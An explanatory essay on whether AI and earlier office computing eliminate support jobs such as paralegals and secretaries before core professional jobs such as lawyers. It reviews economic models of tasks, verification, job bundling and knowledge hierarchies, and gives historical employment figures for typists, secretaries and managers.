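# Are support roles in a profession automated before core roles?

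## What the claim says and how it could be shown wrong

The sequencing claim is that automation leads employers to cut the jobs that assist a professional before they cut the professional's own job. Many forecasts assume this order, predicting that medical transcriptionists will lose their jobs before doctors, clerks before managers, and drafters before engineers. The usual example is paralegals losing their jobs before lawyers.

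In the United States, a paralegal researches the law, organizes files, drafts letters and contracts, and prepares trial exhibits. A lawyer advises the client and is responsible for that advice. Median pay in 2025 was $62,890 for paralegals and $159,670 for lawyers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Paralegals typically need an associate's degree and lawyers a professional degree. For these two jobs, the claim is that paralegals will be the first to lose their jobs to software that can search case law and draft contracts, and that lawyers will lose theirs years later or not at all.

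The claim that support roles are automated before core roles sounds close to common sense, but it is hard to test because people use "support" for several kinds of worker and "automated" for several kinds of event. The answer depends on which definitions are used.

### Who counts as support

A core role is a job, such as lawyer, physician or engineer, whose holders exercise the profession's judgment, bear its responsibility and often hold its licence. A support role is a separate occupation, such as paralegal, legal secretary, medical transcriptionist or drafter, whose work feeds the core role and is supervised by the people in it. A junior professional is a beginner in the core role. For example, a first-year associate at a law firm holds the same licence as a partner, which even an experienced paralegal lacks.

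The jobs of lawyer and paralegal differ surprisingly little by task. Under the American Bar Association's *ABA Model Guidelines for the Utilization of Paralegal Services* (2018), a lawyer may hand a paralegal almost any task that lawyers normally do, as long as the lawyer keeps responsibility for the result. The lawyer cannot hand over responsibility for taking on the client, setting the fee or giving a legal opinion. The association's 1986 definition of the paralegal's job described it as mostly work that "the attorney would perform" without the assistant. The division of tasks also varies by state. Bar guidance in Connecticut and Florida lets a paralegal handle a real estate closing with no lawyer present, while Georgia's Supreme Court advised that a closing is the practice of law.

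Document review shows how this muddles the evidence. In a lawsuit, a firm can assign either paralegals or first-year associates to read thousands of documents and find the few that matter. According to a University of Iowa guide to AI and legal work, review tools reduce routine work that both junior lawyers and support staff used to do by hand. When a firm buys such a tool and cuts its reviewing hours, the cut counts as support work being automated first if paralegals did the reading, and as junior professionals' work being automated first if associates did.

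Clerical workers do payroll, billing, reception and record-keeping in every industry. Some, such as legal secretaries, support a profession, but others, such as payroll clerks at a supermarket chain, do not. Some support roles are also not clerical. The State Bar of Michigan, for example, describes the paralegal title as requiring substantive work, not clerical work. A fall in the number of clerks across the economy is therefore relevant to the sequencing claim only to the extent that those clerks worked for professionals.

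### Four events that people call automation

Suppose a firm's software starts summarising depositions, which a paralegal used to do. The task has been automated, but nobody need lose a job, because the paralegal may spend the freed hours on something else. If the firm then decides not to replace a paralegal who retires, hiring has slowed. If enough firms do the same, headcount falls. The occupation disappears only if the remaining work no longer justifies the job anywhere.

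A large drop in hiring can cause a much smaller drop in headcount. In *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects almost no change in employment over a decade, from 376,200 jobs in 2024 to 376,800 in 2034, and includes AI among the technologies that may limit growth. It also expects about 39,300 openings a year, nearly all to replace people who leave. If employers filled none of those openings, the number of paralegals would fall by about 10 percent in a year without any dismissals. Leaving a quarter of the openings unfilled would reduce the number by about 2.6 percent.

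A comparison between roles therefore has to apply the same test to both. Comparing slower hiring of associates with a steady number of paralegals would suggest that the lawyers were hit first, while comparing paralegal layoffs with the total number of lawyers would suggest the opposite. Task exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up or do, is not one of the four events. *The Capability Ladder* (2026) distinguishes it from displacement, which means a net fall in the demand for labour after counting both the jobs that machines replace and the effect of productivity gains.

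### Why losing tasks is not losing the job

Economists usually connect tasks to jobs through a framework that Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, set out to explain what computers had done to office and factory work. They treated work as a series of tasks and called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. A job is then a bundle, with routine and nonroutine tasks side by side. Their model writes output as

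$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}$$

where $L_R$ is routine labour, $C$ is computer capital, $L_N$ is nonroutine labour and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Computers simply add to routine labour, so as they get cheaper they push down what an hour of routine work can earn. The value of an extra hour of nonroutine work is $\beta\left((L_R + C)/L_N\right)^{1-\beta}$, which goes up as $C$ goes up. If paralegals do mostly routine work and lawyers mostly do not, the paralegal loses and the lawyer gains.

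The model gives a reason for support jobs to shrink first but doesn't explain why core jobs would follow, though forecasters often want it to show both. For lawyers' jobs to follow, machines must also learn to do nonroutine work. In 2003 Autor and his co-authors wrote that very few computer technologies could form a persuasive argument, but that has plainly changed.

A bundle can also lose many tasks and survive. In an example from the same article, on-board computers that direct taxis do the routine part of a job that still needs a driver. According to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), displacement comes when the remaining tasks are too few or too intermittent to sustain a dedicated role. If software takes over 30 of a legal secretary's 40 weekly hours and 10 of a lawyer's, the remaining work of four secretaries makes one full-time job or is absorbed by the lawyers, while each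 lawyer still has most of a week's work.

Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that labour markets price jobs and not tasks, so the effect of AI also depends on how much it costs an employer to separate tasks from the rest of a job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, supports the sequencing claim with a theoretical result. It shows that keeping the top job's tasks together can preserve that job and eliminate the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For instance, a rule that only a lawyer may run the research software could keep the lawyer and remove the paralegal. No evidence from an actual profession supports this result yet.

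Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, doubts that the bundle model is complete. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that there seems to be no identified task at which radiologists still beat AI, yet AI has assisted radiologists without replacing them. If so, the list of tasks leaves out part of the job.

### Three versions that can fail

The sequencing claim comes in at least three versions, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

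In the **task version** of the claim, machines take over support tasks earlier than core tasks. One could test this by measuring the share of working hours in each role that machines now do and seeing which role first reaches a fixed level, say a quarter. This version is wrong if machines take over lawyers' own research and drafting as early as they take over paralegals' work. That could happen, because lawyers both do legal research and document preparation themselves and delegate them.

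The headcount version of the claim is that the number of support workers starts a lasting fall before the number of core workers does. The claim fails if core jobs fall first or if both fall together, and the question is still open if neither has fallen. Automation must also be the cause, because a firm that sends its document work to a cheaper country loses support staff too.

The **lag version** says that core headcount follows support headcount down after a lag of $t_C - t_S$. This is the version that would make support jobs an early warning for everyone else. It is also the easiest to protect from refutation, because a forecast that lawyers will follow "eventually" can never be shown wrong. The forecaster has to name a period, such as five years, and accept that the forecast has failed if the number of lawyers is still growing when it ends.

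Each version of the claim can be true even if the next is false. Machines might take over most support tasks, but support staff could keep their jobs if cheaper services brought in enough clients. The number of paralegals might also fall for decades while lawyers prosper.

### The rival orders

Some forecasters have predicted that core roles would be automated before support roles. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, predicted that the technology would make radiologists obsolete within a decade. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic has instead increased its radiology staff by 55 percent in the past ten years. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compares measures of AI exposure and finds that they converge on high-wage jobs, which in a profession are the core roles. *Beyond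 Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) considers a future in which AI tools let more workers with suitable training do valuable work in law and medicine. Paralegals might then take work from lawyers, which would also shrink the core first, while support grew.

Support and core roles might instead be automated together. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) argues that most forecasts are wrongly based on automating one task at a time, when an AI agent can complete a whole workflow. If an agent handles a contract from the client's first request to the final draft, it does both the paralegal's and the lawyer's work in the same run, so neither role is automated first.

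A third group of observers expects junior professionals to be replaced first. Law firms have slowed their hiring of associates or cut their summer programmes for law students, according to Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026). Gong and colleagues describe iKang, a Chinese chain of health-check clinics that interprets 7 to 8 million medical images a year. After iKang gave the first reading of each image to AI, it needed fewer radiologists, and the reduction fell on the junior ones. Cases like these are easy to misclassify. Junior radiologists are physicians, so by licence the core shrank, but an observer may count them as support because they did the first-pass work.

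Alternatively, there may be no fixed order, and the sequence in each profession may depend on its rules, its customers and the way it divides its work. A handful of confirming cases cannot rule this out. Suppose that support workers, junior professionals and experienced professionals are equally likely to be the first group to shrink. Support workers would then shrink first in a third of professions by chance. Across five professions, they would shrink first in three or more about one time in five.

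### One firm, two verdicts

The measure can decide the answer before anyone looks at the cause. Suppose a law firm has 100 lawyers and 50 support staff. Its support ratio, the number of support workers for each core worker, is 0.5. The firm adopts AI tools for research and drafting, and five years later it has 140 lawyers and 56 support staff. The ratio is now 0.4. Somebody who tracks ratios will report that the firm uses a fifth less support per lawyer. Somebody who tracks jobs will report that support employment rose by 12 percent. Other outcomes from the same start pull the two measures apart in other ways:

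| Lawyers | Support staff | Support ratio | What happened to headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | Starting point |
| 140 | 56 | 0.40 | Both grew |
| 110 | 40 | 0.36 | Support fell, lawyers grew |
| 80 | 45 | 0.56 | Both fell, lawyers by more |
| 70 | 35 | 0.50 | Both fell by the same share |

Whether AI destroyed or added support jobs at the firm depends on how much the firm would have grown without it. If it would have reached 140 lawyers anyway, it would have had 70 support staff at the old ratio, so AI destroyed 14 jobs. If the firm grew because the tools made its services cheaper and the lower price brought in clients, then without them it might still have 50 support staff, in which case AI added six.

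Headcount is the better test of the headcount and lag versions, because those versions are about people losing jobs. A falling ratio is still a useful clue that support tasks are being automated, though a firm that outsources its typing would show the same fall. Neither measure counts junior professionals separately. If the first 100 lawyers included 30 juniors and the later 140 include 20, juniors were the only group that shrank, but the firm's totals would not show it.

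### Where the assumption comes from

The sequencing claim does not seem to have an original source. It is a working assumption in forecasts and commentary, and the closest thing to a source is *The Future of Employment*, which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published in 2013. They estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations, and gave paralegals 0.94 and lawyers 0.035. They wrote that readers could treat the probabilities as "a rough timeline", and expected computerised legal research to complement lawyers in the medium term. Together, these amount to the headcount version of the claim, with a long and unspecified lag.

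But Frey and Osborne set the order of this pair themselves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, and then trained a statistical model on those labels to score the rest. Paralegals and lawyers were both among the 70, with opposite labels. The two scores therefore mostly reflect the judgment of a group of experts in Oxford and are not independent support for it. Frey and Osborne also said that they were not predicting how many jobs would be lost, but commentary dropped this caution. Legal Cheek (2015), a British legal news site, reported scores from the same research as a 3.5 percent chance of replacement for solicitors, barristers and judges and 66 percent for paralegals, and told the paralegals that they were "screwed".

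Lawyers also lean slightly this way. In a survey cited in Texas Bar Blog's sponsored article *What AI Means for Law Firm Hiring, Staffing and Career Paths* (2026), 39 percent of respondents expected fewer paralegal or support roles and 21 percent expected fewer junior associates. Another 22 percent expected support roles to expand. Levanon, a labour economist, finds in American data that clerical jobs are shrinking while the number of lawyers grows, and expects paralegals to come under pressure next.

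In the same remark about radiologists, Narayanan also suspects that most people would deny that their own job could be split into well-defined tasks and automated piece by piece, but find the idea plausible for jobs they understand less well. Economists, consultants and lawyers write most of the forecasts, and they know the paralegal's job mainly from the outside. That may be part of why it seems so obvious to them that support roles will be automated first.

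## Why support work may be easier to hand to a machine, and when it is not

People may expect machines to take the paralegal's job first because they are unfamiliar with it, but also because lawyers already delegate that work. A lawyer who delegates a task has to describe the result they want and then check it, because they are responsible for it. If the firm gives the same task to software, the lawyer is already used to giving instructions and checking the result. Nobody routinely writes instructions for the lawyer's own judgment or checks it line by line, so a firm would have to start doing both to automate it.

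That is a good argument that support roles are automated first, but it holds only if the work is easy to check and the support job consists of tasks the lawyer can describe, neither of which is always true.

### From an instruction to a lost job

Before a worker loses a job to a machine, someone must specify the task, the machine must do it, and someone must check the output. The employer must then find that the worker's remaining tasks no longer fill a job, and give them to somebody else.

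Work is easiest to specify when it is codifiable, meaning an employer can fully describe the output in advance and check it afterwards without much judgment. Entering invoices is codifiable, but advising a client whether to settle a lawsuit is not, because two good lawyers can still disagree years later about whether the advice was right. Levanon argues that codifiability separates the jobs that shrink from those that don't, and that it is different from simplicity. For example, a client can specify and evaluate a translation without keeping the translator's full role, even though translators need years of training and follow no fixed rules. The routine-task framework of 2003 would have counted them as fairly safe from automation.

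*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) tries to measure something close to codifiability. It estimates how feasible it would be to train AI on each of 17,951 tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through repeated attempts that earn a score. Language models rated the tasks on eight features, including how easily someone can verify the result. Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76 out of 100, and payroll clerks scored 75. The models were instructed to consider the job title, so that drafting a letter counts as template work for a legal secretary and as high-stakes work for a chief executive. That is sensible, but it builds part of the expected order into the scores, since a rater who knows that a secretary wrote the letter will tend to call it easy. Two other models produced almost the same ranking, but they were given the same instructions, so their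 agreement does not rule out this bias.

The best evidence on whether machines can do a task comes from simple work. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that over 70 percent of experiments on generative AI and productivity tested simple, well-defined tasks. Much less is known about ambiguous tasks that depend on one another, which take up more of a professional's week than a clerk's.

Checking is where support and core work differ most. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to AI and check the result. The expected cost of delegating is

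$$C_a + C_v + (1-p_a)\,\phi\,C_w$$

where $C_a$ is the cost of running the AI, $C_v$ the cost of checking, $p_a$ the probability that the AI gets the task right, $\phi$ the share of its errors that the check catches, and $C_w$ the cost of doing the task by hand. The last term is there because the worker redoes the task after finding an error.

Suppose that summarising a deposition takes three hours by hand, that the AI costs almost nothing to run and is right 80 percent of the time, and that a half-hour check catches every error. Delegating then takes 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 hours on average, a saving of almost two-thirds. Now suppose that a legal opinion takes ten hours by hand. The AI is again right 80 percent of the time, but checking its work means rereading the cases, which takes eight and a half hours. Delegating takes 8.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 10.5 hours on average, so it is faster for the lawyer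 to write the opinion. The AI is equally accurate in both examples, but checking the opinion takes much longer relative to doing the work by hand.

In the full model, which also counts the harm from mistakes, the worker's best choice is to delegate either all tasks of a given kind or none of them. A small improvement in the AI or in the worker's checking can therefore switch the best choice from one to the other. A support job made up of similar tasks might lose almost none of its work for years and then lose most of it at once. Huang and colleagues also find that people who are poor at catching errors may rationally delegate without checking, which saves them effort but hurts their employer. Employers who notice would want to keep the workers who check well, and these are more likely to be experienced professionals than paralegals or first-year associates.

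*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies a similar comparison to the whole economy. It divides work into four zones by whether it is cheap to automate and whether people can afford to verify it. Machines can safely take over work that meets both conditions. On this account, automation depends on whether someone can measure the output, and a complex task with a measurable output loses its value however prestigious it was. Support work is automated first only if its output is easier to measure than the core role's. That is often true, but a licensed engineer's load calculation is probably easier to verify than a receptionist's handling of an angry visitor.

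Their model also weakens the argument that expensive checking protects core work. Where AI is cheap and verification is unaffordable, firms have a private incentive to use the AI anyway and let hidden errors accumulate. Expensive checking therefore protects the lawyer only as long as somebody, such as a client, a court or an insurer, insists on the check.

Finally, the effect of automation depends on what happens to the worker's remaining tasks. In the model by Garicano and colleagues, AI takes over a task if it is easy to separate from the job, and otherwise assists a worker who keeps the whole job. Freund and Mann, in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, point out that when a machine takes over one task, the remaining tasks become more important, so the effect also depends on what the worker is good at. Software that summarises documents may help a paralegal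 who is good with anxious clients but hurt a colleague who was hired for fast summaries.

### A clerk and a manager lose the same share of tasks

Suppose a company has ten records clerks and ten operations managers, and AI takes over 70 percent of each group's working hours. Each person then has 12 hours of work left in a 40-hour week. The clerks still chase missing forms and answer odd requests. Any clerk can do this work for any department, so three clerks can cover all 120 hours and the company no longer needs the other seven.

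Levanon argues that the company shouldn't conclude from the same arithmetic that it needs only three managers, because the core of the job remains once the automatable tasks are gone. The manager still has to judge, persuade, coordinate and answer for the outcome. The task inventories that researchers use include judgment, though exposure scores treat it as another task exposed to AI. The inventories leave out accountability, which is a property of the position and not a task, so a score that adds up tasks gives it no weight.

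Accountability may protect fewer managers than this suggests. A company with ten warehouses wants somebody to answer for each of them, but one person can answer for three. The need for accountability means the company will keep at least one manager, but not necessarily ten. The number it keeps depends on whether the 12 hours grow back into a full week, either because managers use the free time to run each warehouse better or because the company opens more warehouses.

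Codifiability is also a circular predictor, because it is easy to call a job codifiable once it has started to shrink. Levanon applies the idea to employment figures that were already known, and concedes that the explanation for one exception, the recent recovery in secretary jobs, was made after the fact. Classifying jobs now and comparing the classification with employment in five years would be a stronger test. Levanon does at least name some jobs in which employment should start to fall within two to three years, including claims adjusters and cost estimators.

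### When tasks are separate

The standard formal account of automation is the task model of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, reviews. Production consists of many tasks, and each goes to people or to machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation has a displacement effect, because machines take tasks that people were doing, and a productivity effect, because cheaper production raises demand for the tasks that people still do. New tasks may also appear. In the simplest version of the model, the total pay of a group of workers is

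$$wL = \Gamma Y$$

where $w$ is the wage, $L$ the number of workers, $\Gamma$ the share of tasks they do and $Y$ the value of everything produced.

In a hypothetical law firm, lawyers do 60 percent of the tasks, paralegals 20 percent and machines 20 percent. AI then takes half of the paralegals' tasks, and the firm's revenue grows by 20 percent. With the original revenue set to 1, the paralegals' total pay falls 40 percent, from 0.20 to 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12, while the lawyers' rises 20 percent, from 0.60 to 0.72. The support-first order appears here because all the newly automated tasks belonged to paralegals. If AI also takes a third of the lawyers' tasks and revenue grows by the same 20 percent, the lawyers' total pay falls 20 percent, to 0.48, so both groups lose pay.

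The task model predicts that support roles shrink first if the tasks machines can do are concentrated there, but nothing in the model implies that this is the case. Revenue growth also matters, and it depends on how much more people buy when the price falls.

The model also assumes that employers can assign each task separately. This fits a typing pool reasonably well but a trial less well, because the person who notices that a witness is lying about the documents is the one who has read them.

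### When tasks depend on one another

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in which every step has to go well for the result to be worth anything. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The value of the output is the product of the qualities of the tasks,

$$Y = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

so one quality near zero ruins everything. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer, who can't be mostly on the beat.

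In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add a worker with a fixed number of hours. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better, which they call the focus mechanism. Suppose a lawyer divides 40 hours equally among four tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. If ten hours gives a quality of 1, output is 1. If a machine takes one task, the lawyer has 13.3 hours for each of the other three, and their combined quality rises to (4/3)³, or about 2.4. Total output would therefore rise even if the machine did its task at slightly less than half the lawyer's original quality. On an exposure score, the lawyer would appear to have lost a quarter of the job.

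Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which add up tasks, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another this way. They also find that several tasks can be automated at once even if the technology improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the payoff from automating the next.

O-ring models predict that support roles are automated first if the bottleneck task, the one that limits the quality of the whole, is in the core role and a machine can do the support tasks tolerably well. Gans writes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that judgment is the likely bottleneck in professional services and medicine, while displacement in clerical work may be more direct. But the mathematics also allows the bottleneck to be in a lower-paid role. A paralegal who misses a filing deadline can lose the case, however good the lawyer is.

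The focus mechanism also depends on enough demand for the tasks that remain. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 percent. For a lawyer to fill a whole week that way, the firm must either sell ten times as many pieces of work or find clients who want ten times as much of a lawyer's attention on each one. The protection ends if a machine learns to do the last remaining task, because the worker then has nothing left to focus on. Core roles might therefore prosper for years and then decline quickly, so growth in the number of lawyers now is weak evidence about the number later.

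The position of tasks in the workflow matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out a run of neighbouring steps as one chain. It can then be worthwhile to give AI a step that humans do better, because the step lies in the middle of a chain. Suppose a paralegal finds earlier contracts, a lawyer chooses the best one as a template, and the paralegal fills it in. Once AI can do both of the paralegal's steps, stopping to consult the lawyer may be less efficient than accepting an occasional poor choice of template, in which case AI takes over the lawyer's step too. Existing patterns of AI use fit the model, since a step is more likely to go to AI when its neighbours do. In this model, support roles shrink before core roles if support steps sit next to one another, but the two may shrink together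 if their steps alternate.

Professionals may also keep tasks that a machine could do. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, describes how doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. A lawyer who reads the documents cross-examines better, and so keeps reading some of them. Automating the first few of these related tasks therefore changes output very little, and automating the rest changes it more. Support roles have less of this protection from automation if the people in them never do the cross-examination that the reading prepares for.

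### When automation changes who can do the job

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, examine which tasks automation removes from a job as well as how many. Their model ranks tasks by difficulty. Anyone who can do a hard task can do an easier one, but not the reverse, and each worker has to do every task in the job that machines have not taken over. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining workers spend their time on the hard ones, pay rises and fewer people qualify. If it removes the expert tasks, more people qualify, pay falls and employment grows.

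Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the record-keeping and price calculations that had required some training, and kept the counting and stocking.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
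| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson then looked for the same pattern in 303 American occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and rated the expertise in each task by how rare and specialised its wording was. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations that came to require more expertise, and the reverse happened in those that came to require less. The pattern is well supported, but the explanation for the job losses is less certain. They assume in their model that customers buy much more when an occupation becomes more productive, but acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because customers had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

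Applied to a law firm, this model can reverse the claim that support roles are automated first. Legal research is probably one of a paralegal's more expert tasks and one of a lawyer's more ordinary ones. If AI takes it over, the paralegal's job becomes easier to enter, so paralegals' pay falls and their numbers grow relative to other occupations. The lawyer's job becomes more demanding, so lawyers' pay rises and their numbers fall. The model predicts that support headcount will fall relative to core headcount if AI mostly removes the easy part of the support job, as happened with accounting clerks, or the expert part of the core job.

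A second effect pushes the other way for paralegals. Autor and Thompson find that occupations that lose tasks tend to shrink, whether those tasks are easy or hard. If paralegals lost their legal research, one effect would add jobs and the other would remove them, and the model alone doesn't settle which is larger. The paper's data end in 2018, when computers mostly did tasks that follow explicit rules. AI that can do a professional's hardest tasks would affect the core job most, opening it to people with less training unless a licence keeps them out.

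### When AI supplies the expert's knowledge

Other models study the organisation as a whole. In the knowledge hierarchies that Luis Garicano introduced in 2000, less knowledgeable workers attempt every problem and pass those they can't solve to a more knowledgeable person, the solver. If a worker can solve a share $z$ of problems alone and each request for help takes up $h$ of a solver's time, one solver can support

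$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

workers. With $h$ at one half, a solver can support four workers who solve half of their problems, or eight who solve three-quarters. The arrangement saves the expert's time for the hard cases, which is roughly why a partner has associates and paralegals.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, put AI into this model and find that the order depends on how much the AI can solve:

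- **Basic AI** matches people in the routine layer. The best human solvers move to supervising AI, the routine layer shrinks, and its most capable members become solvers. The least knowledgeable people lose, because they compete with AI and get help from weaker solvers.
- **Advanced AI** matches people who were solvers. It takes over part of the problem-solving and pushes the least knowledgeable solvers down into routine work, so the expert layer shrinks and the routine layer grows. The least knowledgeable gain, because they now have cheap expert help.

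Basic AI produces something like the support-first order, and advanced AI reverses it. A profession could therefore go through both in turn as AI improves, so early losses among support workers would be a poor guide to who loses later.

Both cases assume autonomous AI, which can take on a whole piece of work. If technology or regulation limits AI to giving advice, it cannot replace the people who do routine work and instead competes with the experts who used to advise them. The least knowledgeable workers then gain the most, though total output is lower than with autonomous AI. Rules that limit AI to advising may therefore protect paralegals more than lawyers.

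These results don't apply directly to support roles, because routine workers in the model can become solvers if they know enough. That describes junior professionals better than paralegals, who may know as much as a lawyer and still not be allowed to give a legal opinion. With basic AI, licensing makes the outcome worse for support workers because paralegals can't become solvers. With advanced AI, it protects core roles by preventing paralegals from taking over lawyers' work.

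The model also rules out unemployment by assuming there is always more work than people and machines can do together. Ide and Talamàs drop this assumption in an extension where computing power exceeds the available work. Everybody less knowledgeable than the AI then becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable handle what the AI can't solve. As AI improved, job losses would spread from the least knowledgeable workers upward. Of these models, this extension comes closest to the lag version of the sequencing claim, with support jobs as an early warning for core jobs. But it requires demand for professional work to run out, a much stronger condition than AI being good at clerical tasks.

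### Physical support work and expensive professional hours

Some support work is physical, and a computer cannot do it. In Tomei and Klein Teeselink's ratings, 43.9 percent of tasks need a physical body and score zero. Histology technicians, who cut and stain tissue so that a pathologist can examine it under a microscope, score zero on every task. The pathologist interprets what is on the slide, and software can do some of that from a digital image, so the core role is more exposed than the support role. The same is probably true for a surveyor's field crew or the assistant who positions patients for an X-ray. This pattern holds when the support work is manual and the core work is looking and thinking, and it would end if robots became cheap and capable enough to do the manual work.

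Differences in pay can also reverse the order. At median pay and 2,080 hours a year, a lawyer costs about $77 an hour and a paralegal about $30, before overheads. A tool that saves its user 200 hours a year is therefore worth about $15,400 for a lawyer and $6,000 for a paralegal. If it costs $10,000 per user, the firm will buy it only for the lawyers. Expensive tools should therefore reach the core role first, while the price of cheap tools hardly affects the order.

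Low pay also gives a support job some protection, as long as the AI needs closer supervision than the person did. If AI replaces an hour of a paralegal's work, the firm saves $30, but it loses money if the lawyer has to spend over about 24 minutes more checking the AI's work than checking the paralegal's. The protection fades as AI becomes more reliable.

Saving lawyers time does not necessarily eliminate their jobs, because a firm that frees its lawyers from drafting may take on more clients and hire more lawyers. High pay is therefore better evidence about where firms will use AI first than about who will lose work.

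AI can even enlarge the support role. In *Endogenous Task Bundling*, Gans starts from the idea that a job's wage reflects its hardest task, so an easy task costs more when a highly paid person does it. But delegating the task takes time, because the person who receives it has to reconstruct what went before. AI that briefs a paralegal on a case in two minutes would reduce that time, and the firm might then move more of the lawyer's work to the paralegal. Gans also finds that a job in the middle of the hierarchy can expand if running the machine requires context that the person in that job has. For example, a paralegal who knows where everything in the case file came from may be the obvious person to run the AI.

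## Typists, secretaries and drafters: when professionals take the work over

A paralegal who runs the AI would be taking work over from the lawyer. When computers reached American offices around 1980, work mostly moved in the opposite direction, from support staff to managers. Managers started typing their own letters, and companies employed fewer typists. The number of secretaries fell by a quarter between 1983 and 1998, even though no machine ever did a secretary's whole job.

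### From the typing pool to the manager's desk

Earlier office machines had created support jobs. According to *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, an essay in the economics newsletter Forked Lightning, typists and secretaries grew from under 0.5 percent of American workers in 1900 to 3 percent in 1950, as the typewriter spread. A typewriter was better than a pen only if a trained person operated it, and changing one sentence could mean retyping the whole page. Large companies kept pools of secretaries and lent them to executives who needed something typed.

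A word processor let a bad typist produce a clean page. This helped managers much more than secretaries, who already typed well and spent most of the day on other things. Managers also got the machines early. The Butler Cox Foundation (1984), the research arm of a British computer consultancy, found that professional staff and middle managers were the main users of personal microcomputers. Personal computers were expensive, so people in the core role got them first, and the jobs lost were in the support role.

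### Why a manager would do a secretary's work

Suppose a manager costs $60 an hour and a secretary costs $20. The manager dictates a letter in 10 minutes, the secretary types it on a word processor in 30, the manager marks changes in 5, and the secretary makes them in another 5. The letter costs $15 of the manager's time and $11.67 of the secretary's, or $26.67. If the manager types and corrects it without the secretary in 25 minutes, it costs $25. On a typewriter, where corrections meant retyping, the manager might have needed an hour and a half, which would have cost $90.

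Faster typing by the secretary could not remove the $15, because the manager still had to explain and check the letter. The software only had to make it cheaper for the manager to type the letter than to hand it over. Email and shared calendars had a similar effect on other parts of the job. Forked Lightning describes how secretaries concentrated on scheduling and coordination once typing became less important, and how digital calendars then reduced that work too, until only high-level executives had their own assistant.

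Publishing went through the same change. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) describes how designers used to draw a page, send it to typesetters, mark up the result and send it back. Desktop publishing software let designers revise the page on screen. Employment of typesetters fell, while that of graphic designers rose.

Bessen does not count every such shift as automation. When an airline installs ticket kiosks, passengers do the work that ticket agents used to do, and the total amount of work may not fall. Software has cut the total time spent on the manager's letter from 50 minutes to 25, but the manager now does all the remaining work. A task-exposure score would miss this transfer, because it leaves out how much of a secretary's work a manager could do with the same software.

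Companies may also not have gained from the change. In 1985 Peter Sassone, an economist at Georgia Tech, began twenty case studies of office departments in five large American corporations, originally to measure the benefits of their new computers. Newport's *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization* summarises the results, which Sassone published in 1992. Managers and professionals were spending a surprising share of their time on work that lower-paid employees could have done, and computers were a major reason. Senior marketing staff in one company spent more than a day a week preparing charts for presentations. Sassone calculated that a typical office could save over 15 percent of its payroll by employing more support staff and fewer managers and professionals.

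A saving of that size is plausible. Ten managers who each spend a day a week making charts do eight managers' worth of their own work. Eight managers with two assistants could do the same work, assuming the assistants make charts as quickly as the managers do. At the hourly costs above, the first group costs $600 an hour and the second $520, which is 13 percent less. Companies may have chosen the more expensive arrangement because budgets list secretaries' salaries but not the time managers lose. Twenty case studies in five companies are too few to show that this was true of American offices in general.

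If Sassone was right, though, part of the growth in core jobs came from better-paid staff doing support work. A company that dismisses its secretaries may need more managers to get the same amount of management done. Such a company would have cut support jobs before core jobs, but its growing number of managers would be weak evidence that computers had made managers more valuable.

### The counts

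The US Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (1999) gives the number of people in each occupation in 1983 and 1998.

| | 1983 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries | 3.89 million | 2.91 million | −25% |
| Typists | 0.91 million | 0.58 million | −36% |
| Receptionists | 0.60 million | 1.01 million | +67% |
| All administrative support | 16.40 million | 18.41 million | +12% |
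| Executives, administrators and managers | 10.77 million | 19.05 million | +77% |
| All managers and professionals | 23.59 million | 38.94 million | +65% |
| All workers | 100.83 million | 131.46 million | +30% |

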